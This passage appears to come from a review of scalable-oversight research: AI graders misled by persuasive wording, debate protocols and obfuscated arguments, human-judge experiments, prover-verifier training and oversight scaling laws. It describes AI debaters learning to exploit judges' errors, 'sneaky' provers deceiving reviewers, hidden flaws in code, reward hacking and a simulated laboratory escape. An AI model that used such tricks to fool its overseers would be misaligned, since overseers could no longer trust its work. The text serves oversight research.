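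Style and labels also sway AI graders, though not all in the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models as graders. Three preferred answers padded with extra text, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), graders favored answers labeled as written by a human, or as dating from 2025 rather than 1950. These labels swayed GPT-4o more than Gemini.

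Persuasive wording can affect grades even in mathematics. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised AI graders' scores for wrong solutions by up to 8% on average, and that warning the graders did not remove the effect. The wording would not have affected a program that checks the final answer.

Explanations may mislead judges even when they aren't written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI graders that judge answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the graders' verdicts about as much as one written to persuade. This resembles what happened to the human reviewers in the reading task, except that these graders could see the evidence.

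Most of these experiments used models that have since been surpassed, and newer graders may be harder to mislead. But developers can confirm this only on questions with known answers, and AI graders are most needed for work where the answers aren't known.

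## Whether debate, critique and limits on communication keep human judges accurate

An AI system's persuasiveness is most dangerous when the overseer hears only from that system. A second, equally persuasive system that benefits from exposing the first one's errors might use the same skill to help the overseer find them. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge, relies on this idea.

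### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with critique, in which one system answers a question and another points out flaws in the answer. A person who can't judge the answer may be able to judge a criticism of it. But the criticism may be wrong in a way the person can't see, so the first system needs a chance to reply. In debate, the two systems keep replying to each other until they disagree about something simple enough for the person to judge.

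In debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. During training, the developer adjusts both systems to win more often, much as some Go programs learn by playing against themselves. The two systems may give the same answer, so the rules never force either to defend a falsehood, although most experiments assign sides. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate, because it should have learned to give answers it could defend in one.

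One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Part that Bob disputes |
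|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 + 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 + 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 99–100 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 99 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 99 is prime. The judge checks her sums, sees that 99 is 9 × 11, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has tested one number instead of 100. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough.

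Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking one system's proof. The same judge watching two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

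The method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The assumption holds in the counting game because a false total always contains a smaller false claim, which Bob can find and the judge can recognize. In other subjects, the paper treats it as a hypothesis to test. Its own test used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that identified a digit from six pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters argued for different digits and chose which pixels to reveal. The higher figure comes from debates in which the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance.

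### Biased judges and arguments that nobody can check

People are less consistent than a program that reads pixels. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may have no argument that the judge will accept. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that the success of debate depends on such facts about human psychology, and that researchers should study them by having people play the debaters. The mathematical results don't settle whether debate keeps human judges accurate because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition.

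Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing judges who show less bias, and training judges. They also suggest not relying on debate for questions that people judge badly, which requires knowing which questions those are.

A second objection concerns long arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof of several thousand pages. One debater, Alice, says a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and she and her opponent argue about that lemma until the judge has to check only one small inference. Because Alice has named the first mistake, she can't move on to another lemma if she loses the point. But the method works only if she knows where the mistake is.

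In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a problem with debate that they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the error. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. If an argument has 100 equally plausible steps and one is false, an opponent who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are sound.

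*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory, which is that the honest debater might need an impossibly large amount of computation to defend the truth. The paper proposes new rules that let the honest debater win with a manageable amount, even against an opponent who uses far more.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. In the example above, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being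 true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the prover has to show where the estimates are wrong to establish its conclusion.

The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. A proof that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails is not stable, as the drop from 100% to 37% shows. A correct but fragile argument might therefore lose. This is safer for oversight than accepting a false argument, but it would rule out some work that depends on long chains of reasoning.

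### Experiments with human judges

In 2022, debates of only one or two turns failed to improve human judges' accuracy on hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions from the same data set, QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used later. The judges could not read the science-fiction story that each question was about. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations verified by software. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

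According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attribute the different outcome to how their debates were set up. Their judges decided when to end the debate, could ask questions, and could not see the story at all, whereas the judges in 2022 could read it briefly.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, which used the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. The 21 human judges again could not see the story, and a tool marked which quotations were real. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript, so asking questions may not explain much of the earlier difference.

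Both results are dated, since the first came from human debaters and the second from a 2023 model. Two later experiments used newer models and judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19 with the help of GPT-4o. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were skeptical of the scientific consensus. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and asked judges about ten technologies that most people know little about. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic airliners never existed had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them.

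| Experiment | What the judges lacked | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise on COVID-19 | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Familiarity with the topic | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

Michael and colleagues had no separate group without help, but nearly all of their judges began with close to 50% confidence in each answer. In the last two rows, "no help" is the same judges' accuracy before they heard any arguments. It is a range because the consultancy and debate groups began at different levels.

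Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all four experiments, by 9 to 10 points. The newest result is the weakest. Its percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. They also started at 41%, compared with 51% in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Their 16-point improvement after reading a debate is stronger evidence, because it is larger than chance would explain and those who heard a consultant did not improve.

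Hidden evidence probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows and the last two. In the story experiments, a debater could show the judge a verified quotation that the judge had never seen. Claude Opus 4.5 had no hidden text to quote and had to change a belief by argument, in three statements of up to 100 words each. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

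Judges often had some idea of when they were wrong. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. At the same threshold, judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were right 74% of the time. In that experiment, combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further.

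### What average accuracy hides

Accuracy combines judges' results on right and wrong answers, but an overseer needs to know how often judges approve wrong ones. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges chose the wrong answer in 16% of debates. In consultancies, they accepted 40% of the wrong answers that people argued for. The corresponding figures, calculated from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, are 30% and 63%. In both studies, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was lower with debate than with consultancy, by roughly half or more.

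Debate also has a cost when the adviser is usually right. If human consultants in the first experiment defended right and wrong answers equally often, judges accepted about 88% of the right ones. With a consultant who is right a share c of the time, accuracy would be

0.88 × c + 0.60 × (1 − c)

This exceeds debate's 84% once c is above about 86%. For the COVID-19 claims, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 70%. Judges might behave differently if they knew how reliable the consultant was, but a developer who compared only average accuracy could conclude that a single good consultant is better than a debate. Judges would then accept more than twice as many of the consultant's rare errors.

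*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method, because if a developer trains on the verdicts, the measure should be how much a system gains by being right. It also calls consultancy an especially weak baseline. Debaters in the first experiment won 84% of the time with the right answer and 16% with the wrong one, a difference of 68 points. For consultants, the difference was about 48 points.

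Judges' mistakes suggest how these figures could change as consultants and debaters become more skilled. In consultancy, 52% of mistakes happened because the judge failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should become harder as consultants improve. In debate, 46% of mistakes involved an honest debater who had missed useful evidence. A more skilled honest debater should miss less, but would also face a more skilled dishonest opponent.

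### Why persuasive debaters can make a judge more accurate

Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges, which also had no access to the story. With the best debaters, these judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% in consultancy and 48% without help. The researchers then varied how persuasive the debaters were by using four models, generating different numbers of drafts, and having another model, which was not given the correct answers, choose the draft most likely to persuade a judge.

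They rated each debater by how often it won, with the Elo system that chess players use. If a debater's rating is E_right when it argues for the right answer and its opponent's is E_wrong, the judge picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400))

Judges' accuracy depends only on the difference between the two sides' persuasiveness ratings. If both ratings rise by 100 points, accuracy doesn't change. If the side arguing for the right answer is rated 200 points higher, judges choose correctly 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the right answer was larger among more persuasive debaters, so judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This is probably because a skilled debater with the right answer finds more passages that support it, and a skilled opponent still has to explain those passages away.

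In consultancy nobody produces the opposing passages. If a consultant convinces judges in a share r of the cases where it is right and a share w of those where it is wrong, accuracy is

(r + 1 − w) / 2

If a consultant is right half the time and convinces judges 90% of the time when right and 40% when wrong, the judges are 75% accurate. If more persuasive drafts raise those shares to 95% and 65%, accuracy falls to 65%. If the consultant always convinces the judges, accuracy is 50%. In the experiment, selecting persuasive drafts helped consultants more when they were wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

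The result supports the view that persuasiveness can help oversight, but the evidence from human debaters is weaker. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with more skilled human debaters, human judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Both changes fit the earlier result, though either could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues caution that their models had been trained to be honest, and that debate might not work with a deceptive model.

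### When debate fails to help AI judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate was more accurate than consultancy in every task. But it was clearly more accurate than a judge working alone only when the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see. Even then, it was no more accurate than a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate helped slightly or not at all.

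In a further test, the stronger model chose which answer to defend. When nobody opposed it, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not. When it had an opponent, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept a wrong one. The human experiments imply the same trade-off for a usually reliable adviser.

Debate does not reliably help newer AI judges either. In tests by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had probably learned many of the facts in training and had little to gain. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the debaters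 could classify answers better than the judge.

Debate is mainly meant as a training method, but most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave early evidence that such training helps. Carro and colleagues also describe two results from 2026. In an experiment led by Kenton, debate training produced less reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developer did not intend) than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

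This exploitation, known as judge hacking, revives the original worry about persuasion. Competition cancels out persuasive tricks that both sides can use equally well, but not tricks that work only for falsehoods, such as appealing to something that most judges wrongly believe. A panel of different judges might dilute such an error, but copies of one model share it. When Carro and colleagues gave most of a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges the same false belief, majority votes preserved the mistake, and enlarging the panel from three to seven did not help.

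### Training answers that a weaker checker can follow

Prover-verifier training also sets systems against each other, but without a debate. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in 2024 on grade-school mathematics. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover learned to write solutions that a weaker checker could follow.

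Rewarding correct answers alone had made solutions harder to follow. People with limited time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although the checker in training was a small model. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, programs became harder to read as they became better at passing review.

However, the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore makes correct work easier to approve, but it also produces a model that is better at deceiving reviewers. The developer also needs known answers during training to decide how to reward each solution. Whether easily checked solutions in mathematics lead to easily checked reports on questions without known answers is a separate question.

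*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats a person as a verifier who may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim even when the person performs it properly, and how often the person performs it wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time. It survives five checks at most about 1% of the time (0.4^5) if the errors in each round are independent. But if the person has the same blind spot in every round, five checks may be hardly better than one, so the choice of checks matters at least as much as their number.

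### Oversight as a function of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game that one side wins, and gave both sides Elo ratings for that game. The overseer's chance of success follows the formula that Khan and colleagues used. If the two are equally rated, it is 50%. If the overseer's rating is 400 points lower, it is

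1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11 = 9.1%

A lead in general ability does not always produce an equal lead in a particular game. In debate, more capable AI judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often against the judge. When one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, general ability helped the hider more. But more capable models did better at hiding flaws mainly because their altered programs worked more often, and working flaws were no harder to detect.

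Engels and colleagues then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which then became the next overseer. Every check in the chain must succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of links, the calculated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

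Debate's advantage is large, but a 51.7% success rate is far too low for a safeguard against a dangerous system. The overseers were AI models playing simplified games, and the calculation assumes that debaters oppose each other instead of cooperating to fool the judge. The figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often human oversight would succeed.

### Limits on what the AI may say to a judge

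Debate requires two capable systems and a judge's time for every question. It would be simpler to restrict what a single system may tell overseers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, making the AI write at human speed and length removed its lead over coached debaters. But that experiment measured opinions on policy, so it can't show whether the limits would make people more accurate.

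The debate experiments measured accuracy and also limited length. Khan and colleagues limited debate and consultancy to the same 900-word total to make them comparable, so their comparison doesn't show how a tighter or looser limit would affect human judges. Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of turns made little difference, but their judges were AI models.

Other results on questions with right answers suggest that limits on communication can help or hurt. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people gave up confident, correct answers much less often when the AI stated its answer without reasons than when they could discuss the question with it. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing how a communication limit affects correctness, and it favors the limit when the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, the same limit withholds reasons that might have corrected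 the person. The failed debates of 2022 were very short, and 25% of the mistakes in the debates that Michael and colleagues studied involved a judge who had stopped after one round, as a strict limit would force every judge to do.

An overseer can also judge the work without reading its author's arguments. The experiments in the table above show when this is likely to be wise. For the COVID-19 claims and the unfamiliar technologies, a single consultant left people slightly less accurate than before they heard anything. For the stories, a consultant raised accuracy by 18 points or more, even though half the consultants defended wrong answers, because they provided verified quotations that the judge could not otherwise see. An overseer who cannot see the evidence could ask for it without the accompanying arguments.

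Independent fact-checking is the most familiar safeguard, but the experiment by Recchia and colleagues showed that non-specialists can become more confident in wrong answers after researching them. Part of the difficulty is knowing which claims to check. If a report contains 37 factual claims and one crucial claim is false, an overseer who checks five at random has a 14% chance of checking the false one. A second AI system rewarded for finding errors could name the claim it disputes, so the overseer would have to check only that one. If the disputed claim turns out to be true, the result counts against the second system.

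This combination keeps the useful part of debate without requiring the judge to believe either side. It still fails if the overseer can't carry out the check, or if both systems have learned the same mistake and neither disputes it.
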